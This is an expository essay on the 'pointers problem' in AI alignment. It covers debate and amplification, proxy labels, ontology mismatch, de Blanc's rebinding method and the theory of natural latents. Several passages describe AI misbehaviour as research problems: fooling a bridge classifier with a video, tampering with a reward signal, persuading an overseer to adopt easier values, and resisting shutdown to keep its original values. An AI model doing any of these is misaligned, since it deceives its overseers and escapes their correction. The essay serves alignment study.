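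The difficulty is to say what it would mean for her to judge better. Demski collects several definitions:

- Iterated amplification uses the answer a person would give with the help of assistants, each of whom has similar help in turn.
- Debate uses the winner of an idealised argument between AI systems, with people as judges.
- Recursive reward modelling has people specify what they want with help from powerful AI agents, which people have aligned by the same process.
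- Coherent extrapolated volition uses what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up together for longer.

Each definition also needs a practical method for reaching the judgement it describes. With the two plans, a hundred assistants could each read a hundred pages of both and report back. In a debate, one AI could point to the page where the other's plan closes the hospital. This works only if every bad plan has a flaw that a person can understand once somebody points it out. Armstrong has proposed this as a hypothesis, but it remains unproven.

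Wentworth thought that amplification has to let people compare options that differ in complicated ways, because people only ever compare options, usually ones that differ in a few simple ways. Amplification would not by itself translate a plan that involves things the observer has no concept of.

### Teaching by example

A compressed pointer lets an AI have a goal much simpler than human values, such as cooperating with whatever a certain group of people want, and learn the details later. In machine learning, this means choosing the training signal from which the AI will learn what people value.

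The problem arises even for goals that have nothing to do with psychology. In Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II*, designers want an AI to build bridges and show it examples labelled by people. If a classifier learns to recognise bridges from camera images, the AI can satisfy it by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designers can label examples of this trick "not a bridge", but they can't anticipate every trick.

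If the AI instead learns a physical model of the world first, the classifier can take the state of that model as its input. The video then no longer works, because the model contains a screen and no bridge. But the examples now also fit the hypothesis that "bridge" means the physical situations that people recorded and labelled as bridges for this particular system. This hypothesis always fits at least as well as the intended concept. If a labeller mistakes one aqueduct for a bridge in a hundred examples, the intended concept matches 99 of the labels and the wrong one matches all 100. No counterexample in the training data can separate the two, since the designers would have to give the same example both labels.

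Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything. The AI would then have to describe possible states of its model in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem. A learner might settle on the intended concept without this help if that concept is simpler for it, but the labels alone don't guarantee this.

A successful compressed pointer would give the AI the goal of learning and serving what people value, but it would not necessarily stop the AI from influencing those values.

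### Changing the person instead of the world

Demski distinguishes two problems of "wireheading", which means taking control of a reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. In the easy problem, the AI tampers with its own signal. Suppose a box inside the AI scores how well the town is faring, and the AI plans to maximise the score it will receive. It can then gain by rewiring the box. The remedy, which Daniel Dewey called observation-utility maximisation, is for the AI to use its current box to score the futures it imagines while planning. Rewiring the box would not improve the town, so a future in which the AI had rewired it would score no higher.

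In the hard problem, the AI tries to achieve what people value, but does so by changing their values. Suppose the AI can give the town at most a 0.80 chance of faring well. It could also persuade the observer to care only about whether the town has a clock tower, which it can certainly build. If the AI scores the result by the values she ends up with, persuading her scores 1.00. When the AI controlled the press, she had a false estimate of how the town was doing, but here she may know exactly how it is doing and no longer care.

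A little uncertainty about whose values count is enough to create the incentive. In a calculation along the lines of one by Armstrong and Mindermann, suppose the AI is 99% sure that her original values are the ones that matter, and gives 1% to the possibility that her new ones do. Persuading her and building the tower reduces the town's chance only slightly, to 0.799. The expected score is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.799 ≈ 0.801,

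just above the 0.80 for leaving her alone. The AI also gets to choose which values to instil, so it can search for ones that are easy to satisfy and barely interfere with the old ones.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that an AI without values would have no motivation to learn, so we can't leave it without values until it has finished learning. If it learns while it acts, its current values affect its actions, and its actions can affect what it learns.

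Manipulation is also hard to define. Armstrong imagines an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses another. The outsider may have coerced the agent, freed it from an obligation or changed which button it enjoys pressing. The agent's program is completely known, but it fits all three descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour earns much less reward than it could. Under this definition, leaving people to make their ordinary mistakes also counts as overriding, so an AI that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible might take decisions away from them.

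Several remedies exist, but each has a drawback. An AI could always serve the person's current values, but its goal would then change whenever the person's values did. It could serve the values they had when they switched it on, but it might then resist their later attempts to shut it down. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes an approval-directed AI, which chooses each action according to whether people would approve of it. Such an AI has to rely on a learned model of their approval, and it may lose to systems that plan ahead.

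Of the proposals he had seen for stopping an AI from manipulating its creator's values, Demski most liked one he thought came from Armstrong. It removes the routes of manipulation from the AI's model before the AI makes a decision, so the AI plans as if nothing it does could change those values. Somebody first has to identify those routes, and the edited model can make strange predictions. If the AI's creator, Sally, hears the same speech as Ben, who is just as easy to persuade, the AI will expect the speech to change Ben's mind but not hers. Even an AI that left Sally's values alone could fail her, because its model might have no variable for the things she values.

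## What to do when the AI's world model lacks a thing people value

When an AI's world model has no variable for something people value, the AI's goal lacks an input, however well the AI understands what people want. This ontology mismatch can arise between a person and an AI, or when one agent replaces its own model with a better one.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Some things people value still exist when the world is described in new terms. People wanted clean water long before chemists found out that water is H2O, and the discovery gave them no reason to want it less. An AI whose model contains molecules but no "water" has to work out which molecules count as water, but people don't have to rethink what they value.

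Depression, as people usually think of it, may have no exact counterpart in a more accurate world model. In his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski notes that people talk about depression as one hidden condition behind the symptoms, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Bad sleep, for example, might cause fatigue, which makes people withdraw from their friends, which worsens their sleep. Anyone who believes in the hidden condition believes in an extra fact that could in principle differ while every symptom stayed the same. People can care about that fact even if the psychologists are right and it doesn't exist.

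Ghosts are the extreme case, since no arrangement of parts amounts to a ghost.

Finally, the new model may contain the valued thing but also include distinctions that the old values don't cover. Arbital's essay *Ontology identification problem* gives chimpanzees as an example. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about an animal that has many of the same parts but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. They could know everything about chimpanzee brains and still not have an answer. Any rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions settles the question, perhaps without anyone noticing.

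Philosophers have long studied such cases outside AI. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes simple reduction, as with water, from multiple realisability, where different arrangements of parts can form the same kind of thing, and from incommensurability, where two theories lack common terms for comparing them.

The chimpanzee case also raises a puzzle about any automatic method. Suppose an AI could learn to carry concepts into a new ontology from people's answers to factual questions alone. If doing this well requires an understanding of human values, *implications of automated ontology identification* asks where that understanding came from, since the training data contained no questions about values. One reader suggested that it comes from assuming the concept has a true boundary. People might dispute that assumption in the case of chimpanzees.

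### A machine that makes diamonds

These difficulties can arise even when the goal is much simpler than human values. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an AI with practically unlimited computing power that has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is defined as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Yudkowsky considered the design of such an AI an open problem, even in a simplified version where the AI runs on a computer outside the physics of its world and never meets a similar agent.

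The programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, because something undiscovered could underlie quarks. Even if they do know, they may not be able to find diamonds in the AI's world model. Arbital illustrates the second problem with AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every possible computer program as a potential explanation of what it observes. The programmers know that such a program's output predicts the next signal from the AI's webcam, but they have no general way to count the diamonds represented inside the program. Rewarding the AI for pictures of diamonds would encourage the same trick as the video of bridge-building.

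One remedy is to restrict the AI to explanations the programmers can read. For example, programmers who know the physics of 1900 might allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms. Each atom in the model would have a type, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers could then write a utility function that counts type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

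The real universe is quantum-mechanical, and none of this AI's hypotheses can describe such a universe directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits its experiments is that the universe is made of indivisible atoms and contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The AI therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer and places no value on real diamonds. It behaves as if it valued only diamonds made of carbon that has no smaller parts.

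The programmers wanted an AI that, on discovering protons, would conclude that carbon atoms were six-proton nuclei all along and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and describes it as unsolved. A growing AI would probably need it well before discovering any new physics, because it is likely to find more efficient ways to represent diamonds first.

A commenter on the essay thought the difficulty came from using diamond as the example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the AI's model by hand, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real values. An AI that instead learned from experience what "diamond" refers to would revise its idea of what the word refers to as it revised its understanding of physics.

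This reply works well when the thing still exists under a new description, and it suits language models, which have no handwritten ontology to replace. It doesn't settle cases like carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same kinds of bonds. An agent that valued carbon before it knew about neutrons has to decide whether the heavier atom counts. Yudkowsky's definition avoids the question only because he decided in advance to allow any number of neutrons. Arbital suggests that the AI should ask its programmers about ambiguous cases. But "programmer" is also a concept from the old ontology, so the AI needs a way to keep track of whom to ask.

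### Carrying a utility function across

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which predates the Arbital essays, gives a rebinding procedure for one small class of models. In these models, the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. Each model specifies the probabilities that an action will move the world from one state to another and that a state will produce a given sensor reading. The agent has a utility function U over the states of its old model but now believes a new model, so it needs utilities for the new states.

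The procedure looks for a map f that gives, for each new state s, the probability that each old state o is its counterpart. The new utility is the average

U′(s) = Σ f(o | s) × U(o), summed over the old states o.

De Blanc chooses f by adding a second map, g, from old states to new ones, and looking for a pair that lets each model approximate the other's predictions. The agent can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model with f, working out the action's effect there, and translating the result back with g. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold when the agent starts from the old model. A state and its counterparts in the other model should also produce the same sensor readings.

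De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i)),

where p is the direct prediction and q the translated one. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as q gives less probability to what p says will happen. The procedure adds up the divergences for all states and actions in both directions, along with those for the sensor readings, and picks the f and g with the smallest total. The names of the states play no part in this.

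De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map de Blanc found was as follows:

| New location | Old counterpart | New utility |
|---|---|---|
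| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end. The sensor readings largely determine this. If f matched the new right end to the old one with a probability of only 0.5, the translated model would expect the right-end reading only half the time, which would add log 2, or 0.69, to the total. The locations in between all look alike, so only the agent's movements distinguish them.

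They do this imperfectly, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four. When the agent steps right from the middle of the new corridor, it always reaches location 4. The translated prediction gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 for the right end and 0.14 for not moving. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true at the ends, but the middle location is recovered with a probability of only 0.28.

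The corridor example works out well because the agent's goal is at one end. If the agent had wanted to stand at old location 3, its new utility would be 1 at location 4 and about 0.5 in the middle. The 0.5 reflects an open question about whether the agent should want to be in the middle, not uncertainty about where it is. The procedure treats this question of value as if it were a bet on an unknown fact.

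De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and intractable for large models. His program started with random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different solutions, and he reported the best from ten runs. The method also requires both models to have the same sensors, actions and time step size.

Applying the procedure to ghosts exposes another problem. Let the old model have two states, happy ghosts (worth 1) and unhappy ghosts (worth 0), which produce identical readings. Burning incense makes the ghosts happy, and doing nothing leaves them as they are. The new model has no ghosts and therefore just one state. If f matches that state to happy ghosts with probability p, the total divergence is

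−3 log p − log(1 − p),

because three of the old model's four predictions end with happy ghosts and one with unhappy ghosts. The total is smallest at p = 0.75. The agent therefore gives every outcome a utility of 0.75, with or without incense. Dropping the ghosts from its decisions may be sensible, but the number means nothing, and the procedure has returned a match where Wentworth wanted an error.

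Translating the AI's model of depression into people's model can distort what people care about. Suppose people's model has the same numbers as the doctor's model of the invented illness with five symptoms, while the AI's model has only the symptoms and their effects on each other. A natural translation gives each set of symptoms the probability of depression that people's model assigns to it.

| Symptoms present | Translated probability of depression |
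|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.0001 |

An AI that minimises this number and can relieve one symptom per patient should concentrate on patients with exactly three symptoms. Relieving one symptom in a patient who has all five barely lowers the number, even if the patient feels much better. In people's model, the numbers represent uncertainty about whether a hidden condition is present. The AI's model has no such condition, so the AI treats the uncertainty itself as the harm.

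### Trusting the better model

Demski doubted that people would want a translation. He thought they would want the AI to use a better model than theirs, provided it was better at tracking what they care about. He also objected that a method that looks for the most faithful match will return one even when the best match is poor, and he would like the AI's goal itself to make it stop when that happens.

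He illustrates this with a psychiatrist who also has a philosophy degree and a doctorate in psychology, and has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. A patient might trust this person's judgement of how depressed she is over her own, even if she can't follow the theory. Suppose she thinks that the psychiatrist is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the odds are otherwise even. If the psychiatrist says she is depressed and she thinks she isn't, the probability that she is depressed is

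(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

She sides with the psychiatrist based only on her own beliefs. Demski proposes the same standard for an AI. The AI should pursue people's values using models that people believe track the things they care about. In statistical terms, people need to believe that the AI's estimate of a latent variable correlates robustly with the variable's true value, and not just with their own estimate.

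For depression, this is a clear improvement on the table above. The psychiatrist can convince the patient that depression is a matter of degree, or that her five symptoms are worth treating one at a time, and an AI that tracked depression this way would then treat those symptoms.

This standard's weakness is that it depends on whom people trust. Demski accepts that it is subjective, because hidden variables may not objectively exist and people therefore have to say what would count as a more accurate model of them. Someone who believes in ghosts may consider a medium the leading expert. By that person's standards, an AI that copied the medium would be tracking the ghosts' happiness, and one that reported no ghosts would be missing something. Demski appeals to the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, but this helps only if reflection would change this person's mind.

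An AI could also do without the variable. Under what Demski calls policy approval, the AI follows a policy that people expect to accomplish good things. The patient only needs to expect that the AI's programme of sleep, exercise and therapy will do her good, whether or not she believes that it measures depression accurately or has any such concept. This avoids a dispute about what depression is, but people can only judge policies whose effects they understand. Asking them to rank actions had the same problem. People may also approve of a policy because of a false belief, as a person who believes in ghosts probably would with a policy of burning incense.

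Wentworth replied in the comments that he especially liked the idea of using models that, by human standards, track what people care about. He had reached a similar position. He thought an AI would ultimately have to work this way at some level, because otherwise human values and the AI's model would be incompatible. In his view, other levels could use entirely different methods, as long as people expected those methods to track the right things.

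On this view, tracking is a standard of success and translation is a method that might meet it, so the two don't compete. One good reason to trust a particular translation would be a proof that any two models meeting certain conditions must share the concept being translated, which Wentworth and Lorell later tried to supply. Where there is no good reason to trust a translation, as with ghosts, the standard at least implies that people should not rely on it.

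### When people don't trust their own reaction

Demski made the ghost example harder because a simple preference for ghosts to be happy can seem too easy to be a real test. If there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy, and a person can even keep the preference that ghosts should be happy if they exist. In the harder version, someone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, as does almost everyone they know. The ghosts are at the centre of this person's morality and are the person's reason to be honest, work hard and not murder family members. The person then learns that there are no ghosts.

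Even this needn't defeat an AI that understands the person well, because it could predict how they would change their mind and act on the values they would end up with. So Demski adds that the person wouldn't trust that change. They would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but from where they stand now, they have no confidence that it would be good. He describes three possible reactions:

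- They might drop the ghosts as an explanation and keep everything else, so that lying and killing relatives are still wrong.
- They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts. They would still enjoy physical pleasure, beauty and dancing (except in ceremonies), but would no longer care much about truth, life, family or hard work.
- They might try to separate what they would have come to value anyway from what the belief in ghosts had distorted.

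Demski concludes that this person needs philosophical help to know how to update, and he calls this the essence of ontology mismatch. None of the earlier answers provides that help. Translation fails because the AI's model contains nothing that corresponds to what the person values, and the person has no standard they trust for judging either the AI's model or its policies.

One reader doubted that real people are built like this. Most of what a believer values, such as protecting their family, doesn't depend on ghosts, so it would stay much the same. That seems likely for many people and would make the first reaction the usual one, but it leaves open what the others should do. Another reader pointed out that people who burn incense for ghosts may also be conforming to custom or may just like incense. Since there are no ghosts, the AI would have to look for what they value among explanations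 like these.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers some philosophical help with this problem. Its main example is a people who value warmth in the outside world for its own sake, not just the feeling of it. Their scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. These people could despair because the universe contains no real heat, or they could conclude that heat was always fast-moving particles and go on valuing it. The essay recommends the second response as a default. When something turns out to consist of certain parts, people should feel about those parts, in that arrangement, as they felt about the thing.

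The essay argues that "there is really no such thing as heat" is a value judgement rather than a scientific finding. The judgement is that heat is worth having only if it has no parts. Logic doesn't rule this out, because an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, and so would one that valued moving particles. The essay can therefore appeal only to people who haven't decided yet, and it argues that valuing the moving particles is the more sensible choice.

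The default works for water, and for depression too if people are willing to transfer their concern to the linked symptoms. It needs an exception for beliefs that were false. Suppose that before the discovery, these people had thought heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral theory around it. They should go back to their liking for warmth and attach it to what heat turned out to be, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Arbital gives the same advice to someone who held that goodness is whatever God commands and then stops believing in God. For the person who honoured ancestral ghosts, it means returning to the feelings behind the belief, perhaps love of family or a dislike of being lied to, and working forward again from there, which is closest to the third reaction.

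The essay leaves open the hard question of how far back to go. Many explicit moral theories are incoherent or cruel, which is a reason to discard them and start from basic feelings. But babies aren't born believing that all sapient beings have rights. The idea that God created all souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery, so someone who discarded every value that rested on a factual mistake might discard some of the best ones, possibly including the believer's honesty.

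Arbital suggests that the choice of rule may depend on results that nobody can yet compute. An AI might work out where each rule leads and let one person look at the outcomes before choosing between them. The essay also gives the objection that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future in which people thought so little of a glorious death in battle.

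## When two world models must share a concept

Alice and Bob read the same two newspapers, each of which carries one report about a distant town. In Alice's world model, the town is faring well or badly with equal probability, and each paper independently gets this right 80% of the time. Bob's model has no variable for the town. In it, the first paper prints good or bad news with equal probability, and the second agrees with the first 68% of the time. Both models assign a probability of 0.34 to two good reports, 0.34 to two bad ones, and 0.16 to each way of disagreeing, so reading the reports can't distinguish the models. Only Alice's model has a variable for how the town is faring, which is what she cares about.

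Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. In practice, people seem to get around it. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's problem and ask which conditions would guarantee that two models share a concept.

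### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Their work grew out of a broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's topic page *Natural Abstraction* states the hypothesis in two parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it, and these summaries are the high-level concepts people use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same concepts.

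Wentworth's standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies an observer's uncertainty about their speeds, so detailed knowledge of the molecules soon becomes useless. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box don't change. After a short time, no human, alien or superintelligence can predict the gas better than someone who knows only these three quantities. This argument depends on the physics of the gas and hardly at all on the observer's mind.

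A model can predict well without having human concepts, so the hypothesis has to explain why real models would have them. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. It could predict anything the trees do, but it has no variable for "tree", and somebody would still have to specify which molecules belong to one. A perfect simulation of people would likewise have no variable for human values. Yet neural networks trained to predict often do have a simple counterpart for "tree", such as a single neuron or a direction in their activations. Wentworth's explanation is that no real network has the capacity to track every molecule, so it has to use summaries, and "tree" summarizes the information about a group of molecules that matters for predicting things elsewhere.

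He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a similarly simple embedding of human values. People have values, he argued, in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so values should be one component of the natural concept "human". His largest single doubt was about how to treat such properties. (He gave only 10–20% to the further step, in which training on noisy human data leads an AI to use that embedding.)

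Wentworth later said that his 70% estimate was for the inputs to human values, the things people care about, and that he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that values themselves were natural. The 2020 post doesn't make this distinction, but the difference is large because an AI could have exact counterparts for a town's welfare and its political freedom without a natural variable for how the observer weighs one against the other. The original pointers problem concerned the inputs, so his later reading is still directly relevant to it.

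### Conditions that guarantee a translation

Wentworth and Lorell divide what Alice and Bob observe into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two newspapers or two distant chunks of a gas. Alice and Bob must agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, a condition called agreement on observables. They may disagree about anything else they observe.

Each agent's latent variable Λ must also explain all the dependence between the two parts. Once somebody knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

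P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. The illness in the doctor's model mediates between fever and cough in this way.

The remaining condition, redundancy, is that an observer can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

Suppose both newspapers print the winner, S, of a two-candidate election, and each prints the result of its own prize draw, N₁ or N₂. Then X₁ = (S, N₁) and X₂ = (S, N₂). S is redundant because either newspaper reveals it, and it mediates because the prize draws are independent of each other. S is therefore a natural latent.

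The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. The mediator must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, and since both parts reveal the winner, it must contain the winner. Bob might use a clumsier mediator than S, such as the winner together with the first paper's prize draw, or the entire content of the second paper, but you could still work out who won from either one.

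A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least as much information. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same observations, each can compute the other's latent from their own.

Suppose Alice knows that Bob makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that his latent mediates, but she doesn't know which latent he uses. She can be sure that her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural. The "if" follows from the central theorem. The "only if" holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially, since once he knows X₁ he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. To be sure that her latent is a function of his even in this case, Alice needs it to be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use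 X₂, so her latent must be computable from X₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

In the opening example, Bob does exactly this. He predicts the second paper from the first, and no town comes into it.

### How much noise the guarantee survives

Alice's town fails the redundancy condition because one report leaves her only 80% sure of its condition. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something an observer knows for certain. With L for the town's condition,

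H(L | X₁) = −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

She started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so a single paper removes little more than a quarter of it.

If the conditions hold approximately, so do the theorems. With two parts, the mediator leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy. The town mediates perfectly, but its redundancy error is 0.72 bits, so the bound is 1.44 bits. That bound is uninformative because the uncertainty was only 1 bit to begin with.

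More data quickly fixes this. If each paper carries 25 independent reports on the same unchanged condition, the uncertainty that one paper leaves falls to about 0.002 bits. Any mediator Bob might use then leaves at most 0.004 bits of uncertainty about the town's condition. Wentworth and Lorell describe a similar case in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of flips. The same side wins in both batches unless the coin is nearly fair. Averaged over all possible biases, one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side wins in the other.

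Approximation is necessary because exact natural latents hardly ever occur. They require a deterministic link between the parts, something both parts always reveal. According to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), one percent of noise is enough to destroy them. If each newspaper misprinted the election winner one time in a hundred, no exact natural latent would remain, but the winner would still be a good approximate one, with a redundancy error of 0.08 bits.

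*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects this to two older measures of shared information. Gács and Körner's measure is the most information that an observer can recover exactly from either part alone. Wyner's is the least information that can explain all the dependence between the parts. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal. Alice's pair of single reports has none, because Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, while explaining why the reports tend to agree takes at least 0.46 bits.

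The source of the observations matters more than their noise, however. Suppose all 50 reports are copies of one news agency's verdict, and the agency is right 80% of the time. The verdict is now an exact natural latent, since either paper reveals it and it explains everything they have in common. However many copies Alice reads, she still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the town's condition. The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the agency's verdict, which is a proxy for the town's condition, but not that it contains the condition itself.

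A commenter on *Natural Latents* made the general point that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. Alice could look for better observations, such as what two independent visitors see in the town. But she would have to choose observations whose common cause is the thing she values, which requires already knowing something about how that thing connects to the world.

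### An AI that predicts better than people

Alice and Bob only have to agree about the observations in question, so agreement on observables is a weaker assumption than it looks. It seems odd to assume this of an advanced AI because people want such an AI largely for its better predictions. Bob's latent also doesn't have to be natural, as long as it mediates and Alice's is redundant.

The same reader suggested using this by having a person and an AI start with the same predictions about some future observations, such as a set of hospital tests. The AI would then gather information about the results, and the person could in principle compute the variable they care about from the AI's latent without seeing any tests. The reply accepted the idea but warned that the theorems allow small errors in mediation and redundancy while requiring the two sets of predictions to agree exactly. If the AI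 keeps learning, its predictions are likely to stop matching the person's.

Wentworth and Lorell had already shown how badly this can fail in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Two agents watch a channel that receives a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

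For Alice, the message is a natural latent containing a million bits. For Bob, nothing connects the input to the output, so his natural latent is empty. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two agents' predictions, the measure de Blanc used to compare models, is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the million bits in Alice's latent. Agents whose predictions are close by this measure can therefore have natural latents with nothing in common.

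Fifty bits may not count as close. Bob would consider the two views equally likely after seeing only 50 bits come through unchanged, but until then he and Alice expect completely different things. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this but would like to keep the measure because it fits the rest of their mathematics. They also built a different pair of natural latents for the same two agents by drawing fresh samples of each part given the other. These latents still differ greatly in content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each possible value implies about the channel. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general version of this result, with a bound that gets worse as the number of variables grows.

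Some readers doubted that the example was a failure. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can lead neuroscientists to replace one theory of the brain with another, and nobody would expect their concepts to survive just because the paper was short. Another reader observed that people with two incompatible hypotheses keep both, each with its own concepts, rather than derive a single set of concepts from the mixture.

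This last reply helps most with the pointers problem. If Bob keeps the hypothesis that the channel copies its input, even though he considers it very unlikely, his model still contains Alice's message variable as part of that hypothesis. An AI that had replaced a human theory with a better one could likewise keep the old theory's concepts and use them to work out what people meant. But the AI would have to keep its hypotheses separate, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will.

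### Too many candidates

Even where natural latents exist, there may be far too many. Twenty dogs can form more than a million groups. The dogs in every group share whatever makes them dogs, and those in some groups also share other traits, such as grey fur and three legs. "Grey three-legged dog" can be natural for its group just as "dog" is for all twenty. No AI can learn a variable for every group, and the theorems don't determine which ones it will learn. *A Test Suite for Concepts* notes that the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has raised this worry about human values, because there may be many natural concepts near human values.

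One answer is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. "Dog" links millions of animals across every continent, so it is useful far more often than a narrower latent. That probably explains why people and networks both learn it. This is less reassuring for values, because a proxy concept may cover as much of the world as the intended one. Evidence of "what people approve of" appears wherever people express opinions, and it could easily be more widespread in an AI's training data than evidence of the intended concept.

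A newer theory, condensation, deals with many overlapping concepts at once. Sam Eisenstat published it in 2025, and Demski's review, *Condensation*, describes it as close to Wentworth's work in aims and methods. According to *Elementary condensation*, the theory's main claim is roughly that data have a right set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide the data up well enough will agree on them.

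The theory classifies latent variables by which observations they help to produce. In a good set of latents, for every group of observations, the information in each latent that contributes to the group adds up to a total close to the information in the observations themselves.

In the two-newspaper example, suppose the election winner and the two prize draws are one bit each. If Alice stores them as three separate variables, she needs two of them to reproduce the first newspaper and all three to reproduce both. Her score is perfect because the first newspaper contains exactly two bits and the two together contain three. If Bob packs the same three bits into a single variable, he does equally well on both newspapers together, but he has to retrieve all three bits to reproduce just one, which is one bit more than necessary. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* compares this with the physical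 processes, in which compression mashes all the information together while condensation sorts it into separate droplets, so that a typical question requires only a few of them.

When two agents both have perfect scores, each concept in one model, together with the broader concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. The simplest case is a single natural latent. When the scores are slightly imperfect, Eisenstat can still show that a concept is almost recoverable from its counterpart and some of its neighbours. This approximate result suits human concepts, which rarely have precise boundaries.

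Noise is still a problem for condensation. To reproduce one of the original 80%-accurate reports, Alice needs one bit for the town and 0.72 bits for the paper's possible error, but the report contains only one bit. The excess of 0.72 bits is the same redundancy error as before. The theory also doesn't identify which concept people value. It gives a more orderly list of concepts, but somebody still has to choose from it.

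### Whether the things people value qualify

Most standard examples of natural latents are fairly simple: gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for very rarely discussing concepts such as friendship, loyalty or goodness, which matter most for alignment. The conditions for a natural latent are harder to apply to these concepts.

In the example of the parent who infers a child's happiness from phone calls and visits, happiness would have to explain everything the calls and visits have in common. But both also reflect how tired the child is, how the family talks and what the child prefers to keep private. A variable that explained all of this would be something like the child's whole situation, with happiness as one part. Wentworth thinks natural latents can sometimes identify the parts as well. In a description of an electronic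 circuit, for example, each wire or transistor corresponds to its own physical chunk. The parts of a person's situation aren't physically separate like this, so the same method may not isolate happiness.

Redundancy is easier to satisfy. Although one call reveals little, years of calls might reveal a great deal, much as the 25 reports did about the town. Lasting conditions such as poor health, poverty or a close friendship are probably reasonably close to being natural latents, because they affect many separate parts of a life.

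A reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for creatures with minds like ours. On this view, the physics of a gas forces every observer to use the concept of its energy, but nothing outside human minds forces an observer to distinguish a joke from an insult. Another reader replied that an AI built like a human mind would be more likely to have the concept of love, but that people would find that concept no easier to point to.

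The objection is weaker for an AI that learns from data about people. Human minds are part of the world it has to predict, and people's letters, jokes and marriages carry information about love, whether or not the AI can feel it. Wentworth has similarly argued that people who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see it.

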